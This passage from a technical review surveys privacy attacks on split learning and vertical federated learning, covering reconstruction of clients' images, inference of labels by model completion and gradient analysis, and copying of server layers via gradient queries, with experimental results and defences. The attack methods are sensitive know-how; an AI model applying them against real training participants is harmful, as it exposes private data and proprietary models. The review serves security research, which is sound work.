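- **Decoder:** mean squared error on the server's images − 0.00001 × log *D*₂(decoded private images).

The first discriminator reduces reconstruction error much more than the second. At the deepest standard cut, removing the first raised the error from 0.0212 to 0.0579, while removing the second raised it only to 0.0234.

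Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a standard network of 20 layers arranged mostly in blocks. They kept four to seven blocks, or 9 to 15 layers, on the client. The table shows the mean squared error of the reconstructions, for pixel values between 0 and 1. "Unknown" means the server knew only the size of the client's inputs and activations.

| Client's blocks | SDAR, known architecture | SDAR, unknown | PCAT, known architecture | PCAT, unknown |
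|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0103 | 0.0237 | 0.0257 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0143 | 0.0337 | 0.0289 |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0165 | 0.0382 | 0.0433 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0258 | 0.0568 | 0.0545 |

SDAR's reconstructions at seven blocks were about as good as PCAT's at four, and only slightly worse than those from hijacking. UnSplit's reconstructions were unrecognisable at every cut. UnSplit also took almost two hours per batch of 128 images, while SDAR took less than a fifth of a second.

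SDAR still needs labelled auxiliary data. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (CVPR 2024) proposes FORA, an attack that needs only unlabelled public images from the same domain and uses neither the server's trained layers nor the labels. The server again uses a discriminator, here to train a substitute to produce activations that are hard to tell from the client's. Training also uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of the two sets of activations after several fixed transformations. The server then builds a decoder for the substitute and applies it to the activations from the client's last round.

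FORA's substitutes were closer to the real client than those of the earlier attacks. At the second of four cuts on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the substitute's activations and the client's (1 if they point in the same direction) was 0.81 for FORA, 0.59 for PCAT and 0.20 for UnSplit. FORA's reconstructions were also better at most cuts, although its server had 5,000 images from a different dataset and PCAT's had 5% of the private dataset. The next table shows how structurally similar the reconstructions were to the original images.

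| Cut | FORA, CIFAR-10 | PCAT, CIFAR-10 | FORA, CelebA | PCAT, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.485 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.622 | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.164 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.092 |

At the fourth cut, neither attack recovers much of the image. Shallower cuts are dangerous, especially because the server needs so little to mount an attack.

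### What the server could do with queries

All these attacks work around the server's inability to choose the inputs to the client's layers. To measure how much this limits the server, Erdoğan and colleagues compared UnSplit with an older attack in which the server is allowed to query those layers. The older attack needed 12 queries to produce equally good images on MNIST at depth 1, and 71 on CIFAR-10 at depth 4.

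*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) describes FIA-Flow, an attack that queries the client's layers and requires no knowledge of their architecture or weights. The attacker runs up to 4,096 images through the layers and records the activations. It trains one network to turn the activations into the compressed code that an image generator uses. It then adapts Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, to correct that code in a single step, and decodes the result into an image.

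The researchers tested the attack on ResNet-50, a network of 50 layers in four stages, and used a classifier to label the reconstructions. The classifier correctly labeled 71.3% of them when the activations came from the first stage, 69.8% for the third and 36.8% for the last. When the attack had only 128 images to learn from, the classifier still correctly labeled 27.7% of the last-stage reconstructions.

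A generator trained on a very large number of images can also produce a convincing image of the wrong object. The researchers had a language model describe the original and the reconstruction and judge whether both showed the same main object. The main objects matched in 70.1% of cases for the first stage but only 18% for the last.

FIA-Flow doesn't apply directly to split learning as Gupta and Raskar designed it. The attack needs pairs of images and activations from client layers that stay fixed, as they do when a phone runs the first layers of a finished network and a server runs the rest. During training, the client's layers change every round and the server can't query them. But the server could probably get such pairs by colluding with a client, since clients that train together share the same layers.

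### Depth, architecture and auxiliary data

The attacks differ mainly in what the server must already hold.

| Attack | Auxiliary data | Client's architecture | Access to the client's layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | None | Required | Activations only |
| PCAT | Labelled | Not required | None for the copy, activations for the inputs |
| SDAR | Labelled | Not required, helps slightly | Activations only |
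| FORA | Unlabelled | Not required | Activations only |
| FIA-Flow | Any suitable images | Not required | Queries |

Every attack gets harder as the cut moves deeper into the network, but by different amounts. UnSplit fails with about two layers of hidden weights. The accuracy of PCAT's copies falls gradually. On Tiny ImageNet with MobileNet, it was 79.01%, 78.23%, 75.33% and 68.63% for cuts at layers 1 to 4. SDAR's reconstructions also get worse with depth, but when Zhu and colleagues gave the client every convolutional layer and left the server only 650 weights, the error was still falling as training continued. A client that holds nearly the whole network also gains little from split learning.

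Greater width has the opposite effect. Doubling the number of filters in each layer, and so the number of values in the activations, improved SDAR's reconstructions, and halving the number worsened them. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier attacks looked stronger than they were because researchers had tested them on unusually wide networks with shallow cuts.

Keeping the architecture secret gives little protection against a server with auxiliary data. On MNIST, a PCAT substitute with the client's own architecture reached 97.17%, and a more complex one reached 97.13%. A simpler one reached only 73.6%, so a server that doesn't know the architecture should choose a substitute that is too complex rather than too simple. On CIFAR-10, a substitute built from a different kind of block reached 84.96%, against 88.9% for the right architecture. FORA's results also changed little when its server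 used three different kinds of network.

Auxiliary data matters more, though the server doesn't need much of it. When Zhu and colleagues cut SDAR's auxiliary data to a twentieth the size of the private set, the error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.0212 to 0.0297. FORA still recovered the images' outlines and most of their details with a fifth of its usual auxiliary data.

These attacks can also work when the server's data lacks some classes. Gao and Zhang removed the digit 3 from the server's data, and the network with PCAT's substitute still recognised 94.95% of the threes. FORA reconstructed animals after its server had trained only on vehicles and other objects.

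A mismatch in the kind of image hurts the attack more, at least for faces. The structural similarity of FORA's reconstructions on CelebA was 0.476 when the server used faces from a different collection, and 0.777 when it used faces from CelebA itself. One would expect this of an attack that, like feature-space hijacking, compares only collections of activations.

None of these attacks succeeds when the server has no auxiliary data and doesn't know the architecture. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether an attack could succeed under those conditions, but expect it to be very hard.

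PCAT and SDAR also depend on the server having layers it trained together with the hidden ones, and PCAT needs little else to make its copies. An outsider who wants to copy a hosted model has no such layers.

### How distance correlation and noise fared

Distance correlation, a defence that makes the client's activations depend less on its inputs, did not protect the client's layers from being copied in the tests on UnSplit and PCAT. Erdoğan and colleagues applied it to a client with a depth of 3, giving the privacy term a weight of up to 1. At a weight of 1, the client's network classified 96.34% of MNIST images correctly and the copy 96.35%. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 82.28% and 82.65%. The reconstruction error on MNIST rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.078. But these weights are mild, since the defence began to work against hijacking only at weights in the thousands.

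Gao and Zhang tested a wider range of weights, using a loss that gives distance correlation a weight of α and the task 1 − α. On MNIST, as α rose from 0 to 0.8, the accuracy of the client's own network fell from 99% to 94.33%, while the copy stayed between 1 and 3.6 points behind it. On CIFAR-10, the client's accuracy fell from 93.2% without the defence to 62.61% at α = 0.6, and the copy's gap narrowed from 10.4 points to 7.5. The defence greatly reduced the client's accuracy but did little to stop the copy from matching it. PCAT needs only activations that the server's layers can use, and the client must send these however little they reveal about the inputs.

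The defence does give the client's inputs some protection, with a modest loss of accuracy. With α at 0.4 on CIFAR-100, SDAR's error nearly doubled, from 0.022 to 0.041, while accuracy on the training data fell from 96.3% to 94.3%. With α at 0.8 on CIFAR-10, FORA's structural similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.56, and test accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The images remained recognisable, however, and both papers conclude that the defence is inadequate.

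The two kinds of theft differ even more sharply in how they respond to random noise added to the activations. In Gao and Zhang's test on Tiny ImageNet, strong noise raised the reconstruction error tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.369, but the copy's accuracy rose from 74.52% to 79.45%, close to the client network's 80.07%. They suggest that noise slows the client's training and lets the substitute keep pace. Against FORA on CIFAR-10, the strongest noise cut structural similarity from 0.83 to 0.39 and lowered the accuracy of the client's network by less than one percentage point. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* groups noise with defences of limited effect, but these figures suggest that noise is the most useful of the three defences the paper tested, which also included differential privacy.

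*LightSplit* instead reduces how much the client sends. The client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix, which cuts the number of values sent by a factor of 8 to 32. An extra loss term pulls the activations of examples with the same label closer together, so that they reveal less about any one example. The method made reconstruction up to seven times worse while the network kept 97.3% of its original accuracy.

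The method has no formal guarantee. Its designers note that an attacker with a good generative model of the data can recover a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has values. The method is meant to protect the inputs, and it probably does little to prevent the server from making a functional copy. The server knows the matrix, so it could apply the same projection to its substitute's activations and train the substitute as before.

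## Model completion: filling in the missing layers from a few labelled examples

Some organisations use split learning because they have different data about the same people, like the car rental company and the bank mentioned earlier. This is called vertical federated learning. The party with the labels, here the rental company, usually runs the server's layers as well. The likely attacker is now the client, here the bank, which wants the labels. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might sell the labels or use them to build a similar business.

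A client has only the model's first layers, so even after training it can't make predictions by itself. In model completion, the client adds new layers in place of the missing ones.

### Passive completion

The attacker follows the protocol until training ends and then works alone.

1. It adds new layers with random weights, called a head, to its own trained layers.
2. It obtains a few labelled examples, for instance by buying them from its employees.
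3. It trains the combined network on these and on its many unlabelled examples. It uses a method called MixMatch, in which the network guesses labels for the unlabelled examples and learns from the guesses.
4. It runs a person's data through the network to predict the label, whether or not that person was in the training set.

Few labelled examples are enough because the label holder's gradients have already trained the attacker's layers to pick out whatever helps predict the labels.

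Fu and colleagues tested this on six datasets with two parties, each holding half of every image, text or record. CINIC-10 is a larger set of photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, Yahoo Answers is a text classification task, and Criteo records whether people clicked on advertisements. BHI contains images of breast tissue. The table also includes the active version of the attack, described below.

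| Data | Labelled examples | Training labels inferred, passive | Training labels inferred, active | New examples, passive | New examples, joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 80.2% | 84.8% | 63.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 62.7% | 67.3% | 43.2% | 75.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 72.1% | 78.2% | 54.4% | 73.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| Criteo | 100 | 68.3% | 68.8% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
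| BHI | 70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

For CIFAR-100, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. The BHI figures are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

To see how much the trained layers contributed, the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with the same architecture but random starting weights. With ten labelled images, one per class, the original attack inferred 65.5% of the training labels and the random-weight version 11.6%, barely better than guessing. With 320 images, the figures were 85.4% and 32.9%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the trained layers, because the researchers left out the flipped and cropped copies of images that MixMatch normally trains on, which an attacker starting from scratch could use.

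The attacker's own data limits what it can infer. On Criteo, a passive attacker with an eighth of the features could infer almost nothing, while one with more than 35% of them got over 65% of the labels right.

### Active completion

During training, the active attacker also multiplies the update for each weight in its own layers by a factor. This factor is 1 plus the ratio of the current running average of the weight's gradient to the previous one, kept within fixed limits. Updates therefore grow while a weight keeps moving in one direction and shrink when it reverses. Raising the learning rate instead would make the weights overshoot good values.

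The attacker's layers then improve faster than the other parties', and the label holder's layers come to rely on them more. Fu and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with heat maps, in which the pixels that mattered most for a prediction shifted towards the attacker's half of the image. Better layers make completion more accurate. The gain was largest for an attacker with little data, whose accuracy rose to about 60% with an eighth of the Criteo features.

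The joint network's performance changed by less than two points on every dataset, so the label holder has little reason to suspect an attack. The attack weakens as more clients join. With ten clients sharing the BHI data evenly, its F1 score was 0.64. The score rose to 0.76 when the attacker secretly added two features that other clients also held, as a bank might if it also knew customers' incomes.

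The label holder can add noise to the gradients, send only the largest ones or round them, but these defences harm the joint network about as much as they harm the attack. The best of them lowered the attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25%, but also cut the joint network's accuracy from 81% to about 60%. The attacker's layers are part of the joint network, so gradients that are less useful for training them also make the joint network worse.

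*VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this trade-off by hiding some of the client's layers from the client itself. The client and the label holder each keep a random share of every weight in those layers and compute with the shares jointly. Model completion then worked no better than with random client layers. The joint network lost at most 0.34% of its accuracy on average, and training a language model with 67 million weights took 1.8 times as long.

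But to choose which layers to hide, the label holder trains its own copy of the client's layers on auxiliary data, the same way PCAT builds its substitute client. To protect the labels, the label holder therefore does something very close to attacking the client.

### Reading labels from the gradients

Completion uses what the attacker's layers have learned, but an attacker can also get labels directly from the gradients. This is easiest when the label holder has no layers and only adds up the clients' outputs. The gradient for each class is then the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct, the client receives 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the negative number marks the label. Fu and colleagues recovered every training label in all six datasets this way.

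UnSplit includes a similar attack for the U-shaped version of split learning, with the server as the attacker. The server creates a layer with the same structure as the client's final layer but random weights. It computes the gradients that each possible label would produce and picks the label whose gradients are closest to those it received. Erdoğan and colleagues report perfect accuracy, but only when the client keeps a single layer at the end and trains on one example at a time. In a single layer, the gradient for each class's weights is the incoming activation multiplied by the same difference as before (the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, or minus 0 for any other), so it reveals the label in much the same way.

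Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit*, extended the idea to several hidden layers, with the client as the attacker again. The client records the activations it sends and the gradients it receives. It then replays the training with substitutes for the label holder's layers and for the labels, and adjusts both to minimise

gradient mismatch + λ₁ × label uncertainty + λ₂ × class imbalance.

The first term measures the distance between the replayed gradients and the recorded ones. The second falls when each substitute label concentrates on one class and the substitute layers predict that class. The third compares the overall class proportions with those the attacker expects, for example from the known prevalence of a disease. The attacker tries 500 combinations of settings and keeps the one with the smallest gradient mismatch.

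The next table shows the share of training labels that each attack recovered when the label holder had two layers. Model completion used four labelled examples per class.

| Data | ExPLoit | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.5% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 15.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.6% | 6.9% |

Completion is limited by the quality of the attacker's layers, which had trained for just ten passes through the data. ExPLoit doesn't depend on their quality, but it can only label examples from the training set. The attacker could then use those labels for completion, which would let them predict labels for new examples too.

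The scores for ExPLoit measure how well it groups examples with the same label. To work out which label each group has, the attacker needs one known example per class, or classes of clearly different sizes. ExPLoit also gets worse when the label holder keeps more layers hidden from the attacker, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 94.4% to 65.7%.

In the same tests, UnSplit's method recovered 11% of the labels on CIFAR-10, about as many as guessing would. Kariyappa and Qureshi credit ExPLoit's success with multi-layer networks to the two extra terms in its loss. Without either term, ExPLoit's accuracy fell to 20.4% on CIFAR-100. But it still recovered 99.8% of the labels on CIFAR-10, so its advantage over UnSplit on that dataset probably comes from the long search for good settings.

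### A dispute over what the attacker's layers know

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, reject the usual explanation of completion. They argue that the client's layers mostly extract general features of the data, and the label holder's layers match these features to labels. On this account, completion succeeds only because examples with the same label already look alike, so they call its high accuracy "largely an illusion".

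The paper supports this with estimates of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. On five image datasets, the label holder's layer outputs had up to 13 to 307 times as much mutual information with the labels as the client's, depending on the dataset. The gap grew as more clients joined, each with fewer features.

They also offer a proof that mutual information with the labels rises from layer to layer, but it assumes that the labels depend on the inputs only through the network. That is true of the network's predictions but not of the real labels, which exist before training. Mutual information with the real labels can't rise within a client's layers, because each layer works only from the output of the layer before. The estimates may instead reflect how easy the information is to find, which still matters to an attacker with few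 labelled examples.

The main experiment gives the network new labels that fit the data less naturally, such as whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. On MNIST, the attacker gets about 93% of the odd-or-even labels right, close to the 93.9% for the ten digits. The reported figure for odd or even is 18.7% because the researchers adjust for guessing. They divide the accuracy on the new task by what guessing would score there (50%) and multiply by what guessing scores on the original task (10%). A perfect attack on the odd-or-even labels would score 20% on this scale.

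The same applies to CIFAR-10 with its classes merged into five groups. The reported accuracy fell from 29.6% to 23.5%, but the attacker inferred 47% of the new labels, compared with 20% for guessing. These results don't show that completion fails when labels fit the data badly. A second attack, which only clusters the activations, did drop to the level of guessing on a dataset of house numbers.

The evidence for moving the cut is better, because those tests use the original labels and need no rescaling. When the researchers moved three layers from the client to the label holder, the accuracy of model completion fell from 83.9% to 64.5% on the house numbers and from 52.8% to 26.5% on CINIC-10, but only from 96.5% to 93.9% on MNIST. The joint network was as accurate as before or slightly more accurate. Fu and colleagues had expected the attacker's layers to reveal more the closer they are to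 the output.

But an earlier cut also exposes more of the client's inputs, as SDAR and FORA showed, so Liu and colleagues warn against moving it too far. The position of the cut therefore trades the label holder's privacy against the client's.

### An attack without labelled examples

*LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labelled examples. Its Label Enumeration Attack uses the first round of training to find which labels belong to which groups of examples.

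1. The attacker sorts its own data into as many clusters as there are classes.
2. For every possible assignment of labels to clusters, it makes a copy of its starting layers and adds a new head.
3. It trains each copy for one round and compares the gradient for its layers with the one from the first round of real training.
4. It keeps the copy with the most similar gradient and finishes training it.

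Ten classes allow 3,628,800 ways to assign labels to clusters, and testing them all would take about three years. A faster version assigns labels to two clusters at a time, which requires only 190 copies and took 82 minutes.

On MNIST, the attacker held 18 of the 28 strips of pixels in each image and inferred 82.8% of the labels. Without labelled examples, completion did no better than guessing. On a set of tumour measurements, accuracy was between 91.5% and 96.4%. Accuracy reached up to 94% on a credit dataset, but this is less impressive because one class is about ten times as common as the other, and always choosing it would score about 91%.

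If the label holder has its own layers, the attack requires those layers to start with positive weights. This is a serious restriction because networks normally start with a mixture of positive and negative weights. The clusters must also match the labels, so Liu and colleagues' objection applies more to this attack than to completion. Odd and even digits don't form two natural clusters, so the attack would probably fail on that task.

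The label holder can also secretly rename the classes before training. The attacker can still group examples by class, but it can't tell which class is which unless it has a few labelled examples or the classes differ greatly in size.

### Labels and a predictor, but no weights

None of these attacks gives the attacker the label holder's weights. In completion, the new head only has to give the right answers for the attacker's own data, and it may have a different architecture from the layers it replaces. The completed network was also less accurate than the joint one. On new CIFAR-10 images, it classified 63% correctly from half of each image, while the joint network classified 82.8% correctly from both halves. The attacker still gains the labels and a predictor it can use alone, so the bank, for instance, could judge which drivers are risky without the rental company.

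Jiang and colleagues compared gradients instead of weights because networks trained on the same data can end up with quite different weights. In one test on the tumour data, a copy trained on the wrong labels had weights closer to the real client's (cosine similarity 0.946) than the copy trained on the right labels did (0.705). But the wrong-label copy's first-round gradient pointed almost the opposite way from the real client's.

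A client that has labels can use the same method against the server's layers. In Train-ME, one of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested, the client trains new layers on top of its own to get a functional copy of the server's layers.

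## Model extraction by a client that can only ask for gradients

Train-ME needs only some labelled images and the trained client layers, which every participant already holds. Li and colleagues compared it with four attacks that also use the server's gradients, to see how much more a client can steal by querying the server.

The attacker is one client in split federated learning. It knows the loss function and the architecture of the server's layers, and it can ask for gradients but never sees a prediction. It wants a functional copy of the server's layers. With that copy, it can use the whole network without the server. It can also search the copy for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, and try them on the original.

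The server can't easily refuse gradient queries, because honest clients need the gradients to train their own layers.

### What a gradient reveals about a single layer

Suppose the server holds one linear layer with a single output. It multiplies the client's three activations by the weights 2, −1 and 3 and adds up the products. The client sends three zeros with the label 1, so the server predicts 0. With squared error, the gradient for the prediction is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2. The gradient for each activation is −2 times its weight, so the client receives −4, 2 and −6. It divides these by −2 to recover all three weights exactly.

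If the server returned only predictions, the client would need three queries, one for each weight. The difference grows with the number of input features. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) recovered a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits from one gradient query and the output for the same input. With outputs alone, they would have needed 784 queries, one for each pixel.

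A layer that chooses between ten classes has a set of weights for each class, and one gradient mixes them together. The client can send the same all-zero input ten times, with a different label each time. Subtracting the gradient for the label "cat" from the gradient for "dog" gives the cat weights minus the dog weights. Predictions depend on the weights only through such differences, so ten queries are enough.

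### Adding a hidden layer

Milli and colleagues also studied networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input. The gradient changes only when a unit switches, and it then jumps by that unit's contribution.

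Take a network with two inputs and two units, whose output is

3 × ReLU(*z*₁ − *z*₂) + 2 × ReLU(*z*₁ + *z*₂).

At the input (1, 2) only the second unit is on, and the gradient is (2, 2). At (2, 1) both are on, and the gradient is (5, −1). The difference, (3, −3), equals the first unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight. The algorithm finds such pairs of points as follows.

1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs.
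2. Find two points on it with different gradients, and keep halving the gap between them until they are so close that probably only one unit switches in between.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other to get that unit's weights.
4. Continue along the line to the next unit.

The difference doesn't determine the sign. A unit that computes 3 × ReLU(*z*₂ − *z*₁) would be on at (1, 2) and off at (2, 1), and would change the gradient by the same (3, −3). Milli and colleagues use the network's outputs to determine the signs. In the example, the output at (2, 1) is 9 with the first version of the unit and 6 with the second.

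Li and colleagues treat this as a limit on a client that sees only gradients, but it is a weak limit. The network has no constant terms, so its output is the sum of each input times its gradient, here 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 9. An attacker who has the output's gradient can therefore calculate the output.

For a network with *h* hidden units, the algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to *h* log *h*, regardless of the number of inputs. A network with 784 inputs and 50 hidden units has 39,250 weights, and each gradient query returns 784 numbers, while an output query returns one. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues left open whether the result extends to networks with another layer.

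For larger networks, they trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients rather than recover its exact weights. The table shows the rounded number of queries the copy needed to reach about the same accuracy with and without gradients.

| Network copied | Outputs only | Outputs and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1,000 | 10 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 100 |
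| VGG-11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | about 10 times as many as with gradients | |

The advantage of gradients shrank as networks became more complex, from a factor of about 1,000 for a single layer to 10 for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which are standard image networks with 11 and 18 layers. A wrong guess about the architecture can shrink it further. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG-11, but the advantage was still a factor of 10 when the attacker used a VGG-11 to copy a ResNet-18.

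Gradients help most when the attacker has no suitable images. With random noise as input, the copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 queries that returned only outputs.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, calls raw gradients "near-parameter oracles". That is a fair description for shallow networks. For deeper ones, the review's figures show that gradients reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but the number remains large. MEGEX, an attack that generates its own images, reached 81.13% on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million gradient queries, while a comparable attack without gradients needed 20 million.

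### How a client can recover predictions the server withholds

A split learning client receives only the gradient of the loss, whereas Milli and colleagues' attacker receives the output. But a client that chooses its own labels can usually work out the server's predictions from the gradient. This undermines Li and colleagues' assumption that a server can block ordinary copying attacks by withholding its predictions.

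The usual loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. The client sends the same activations once for each class, with a different label each time. The gradients it gets back, each multiplied by the probability of its class, add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the activations are. The client doesn't know the probabilities, but it can use this fact to solve for them. With two classes and one activation, suppose the gradients are −0.6 for the first label and 1.4 for the second. The only probabilities that make −0.6 × *p*₁ + 1.4 × *p*₂ equal zero are 0.7 and 0.3.

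With ten classes, this takes ten queries per input. The cut layer must have at least nine values, as it does in any practical network. The weights must also stay the same across the queries, so the client should send all ten in one batch. This requires the server's layers to process each example in the batch separately, which some common layers don't do. A server could detect the attack by looking for identical activations with contradictory labels.

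So the rule that the server returns no predictions gives less protection than it seems to.

### Five ways to copy the server's layers

In the last step of all five of Li and colleagues' attacks, the client attaches new layers with the server's architecture to its own trained layers, and trains them. The attacks differ in where the training signal comes from.

- Craft-ME starts from random noise and a chosen label. The client sends the activations, continues the backpropagation through its own layers as far as the input, and adjusts the input until the loss is low. It then trains the copy on many such inputs and their labels.
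- GAN-ME uses the same gradients to train an image generator, which can then produce as many labelled examples as the client wants.
- GM-ME trains the copy to return the same gradients as the server for the same activations and labels. This is the nearest relative of Milli and colleagues' method.
- Train-ME uses a small set of labelled images and no gradient queries.
- SoftTrain-ME uses the same images, but with gradient queries the client replaces each label with a graded one, which might give "cat" most of the weight and "dog" a little.

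The first two need no images, so a client that contributes no data to the training could use them.

### What happened with frozen weights

Each gradient query gives the client information about the server's weights at that moment. The client can combine the results of many queries if the weights are frozen, or if they change little because the parties are only fine-tuning a trained network. When the network is trained from scratch, the server updates its weights after every batch, so gradients from early rounds don't describe the current network.

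Li and colleagues tested both cases on a VGG-11 model trained on CIFAR-10, which had an accuracy of 91.89%. With frozen weights and five layers hidden from the client, their best attack produced a copy with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of hidden layers rose from five to eight, which left the client with only three.

Train-ME did about as well as the best attack that used gradients. It had 1,000 images in the frozen case, or 2% of the training set, and in the other case each client had 5,000. A copy's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the gradients revealed the server's weights. Much of that accuracy comes from the client's own trained layers, as in model completion. A five-layer copy needs few examples when the six layers below it do most of the processing, but an eight-layer copy on top of three layers has much more to learn.

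The number of queries needed is less of an obstacle here than with a commercial interface. Li and colleagues tested attacks that used 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 gradient queries. A client with 10,000 images that trains for 200 passes receives two million gradients just by following the protocol.

The attacks were weaker on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet images and on ResNets.

### Copying a network while it trains

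The attacks that depend on gradients did much worse when the weights were changing, and some lost more than 40 points. *EMGAN*, a follow-up by Li, Chen and colleagues, much the same group, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, tried to fix this. They sent the same input to the server throughout training and found that the average size and spread of the gradients changed drastically from one pass to the next.

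They kept the basic idea of GAN-ME and made three changes.

1. The client trains its copy from the first round of split learning instead of waiting until the end.
2. It uses ten generators in turn. A single generator tends to produce nearly identical images for each class, a common fault known as mode collapse.
3. It adds a scaled real or generated image to each generated one and sends the mixture to the server, so that the gradients teach the generator to make mixtures the network recognises.

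With the first change, the copy learned more slowly from the shifting gradients than from consistent ones but, surprisingly, ended up more accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that images generated against the half-trained network are varied and easy to learn from, so they act like a beginners' course. When the client began 50, 100 or 150 passes into training, its copy improved quickly at first and then stalled at a lower accuracy.

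The next table shows the copy's accuracy after each addition, for a client with 50 images and for one with none. The server held five layers of VGG-11, and the original network reached about 90% on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | 50 images | No images |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 71.71% (Train-ME) | 45.45% (GAN-ME) |
| Copy trained from the start | 76.45% | 74.06% |
| One generator added | 79.47% | included above |
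| Ten generators | 80.53% | 75.45% |
| Mixed images (full EMGAN) | 83.65% | 81.25% |

When the client has no images, all the information in the copy beyond the client's own layers comes from the gradients, so 81.25% is the best evidence in this line of work that gradient queries alone can carry a lot of information out of a changing network. The gradients contribute less when the client has some images. EMGAN was 7 points better than Train-ME started early with 50 images, but only 1.3 points better with 200 images (85.85% against 84.56%).

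Images can even make the attacker's copy less accurate when the clients hold different kinds of data. In one test, where each client had images from only two of the ten classes, EMGAN with 50 images reached 19.49% accuracy, roughly as expected for a copy that had mostly learned two classes. The version without images reached 65.47%, slightly more than the 63.25% of the network it was copying, whose accuracy the uneven data had reduced.

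The copies also improved when there were more clients. For copies made without images, accuracy rose from 81.25% with five clients to 87.66% with fifty. But training also grew from 200 passes to 2,000, because only some of the clients took part in each round, so the longer training may explain the improvement.

EMGAN gets weaker as the number of classes or hidden layers grows, which Li, Chen and colleagues list as its main limitations.

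### Exact weights in deeper networks

None of these attacks on a split network recovers the server's weights. Researchers have separately tried to recover the exact weights of deeper networks, using methods from cryptanalysis. These methods generally work from outputs or labels, and they extend the idea behind Milli and colleagues' algorithm. The attacker looks for inputs at which a unit switches on or off, works out that unit's weights up to scale and sign, and moves to the next layer after resolving the current one.

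Determining each unit's overall sign is difficult at every layer. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that multiplying a unit's weights and constant term by a negative number leaves their ratios unchanged but reverses the side of the boundary on which the unit is active. Early attacks used a lot of computation to search through the possible signs, and later ones used better procedures.

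These attacks now work with labels alone, but only on very small networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that extracts trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that are never or almost never on, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 98% of random inputs. Finding the inputs at which units switch on or off still took many queries.

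More access doesn't necessarily let an attack recover deep layers. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their attack gradients, hidden-layer activations and some use of the victim's weights, far more than a split-learning client gets. On their largest artificial network, it still recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer when the network used ReLU. With Leaky ReLU, it recovered between 51 and 57 units in that layer, probably because Leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of each negative number through, so a unit still passes on a small signal when it is off.

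When Biswas and colleagues removed the attack's access to the victim's weights, the attack got more of the signs wrong, but the finished copy's predictions still agreed closely with the original's.

### Defences, and a conflict between the client's secrets and the server's

The most obvious defence is to keep more layers on the server, which made extraction harder in Li and colleagues' tests and in EMGAN's. But it also exposes more of the clients' images, the same conflict that arose over protecting labels.

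In the EMGAN experiments, the researchers protected the clients' privacy by giving them the smallest number of layers that kept the mean squared error of images reconstructed by an inversion attack above 0.025. For VGG-11 this was six layers on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. Protecting against newer attacks such as SDAR would require giving the clients even more layers, which makes the server's layers easier to copy. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest addressing this with training methods that make activations harder to invert, since the clients could then hold fewer layers with the same privacy.

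Li and colleagues proposed L1 regularisation of the client's layers as a defence. It adds the sum of the absolute values of those layers' weights to the loss, which pushes many of the weights towards zero. The client's layers then extract features that are less useful to an attacker, but the joint network also becomes significantly less accurate because the server's layers have to work with the same features.

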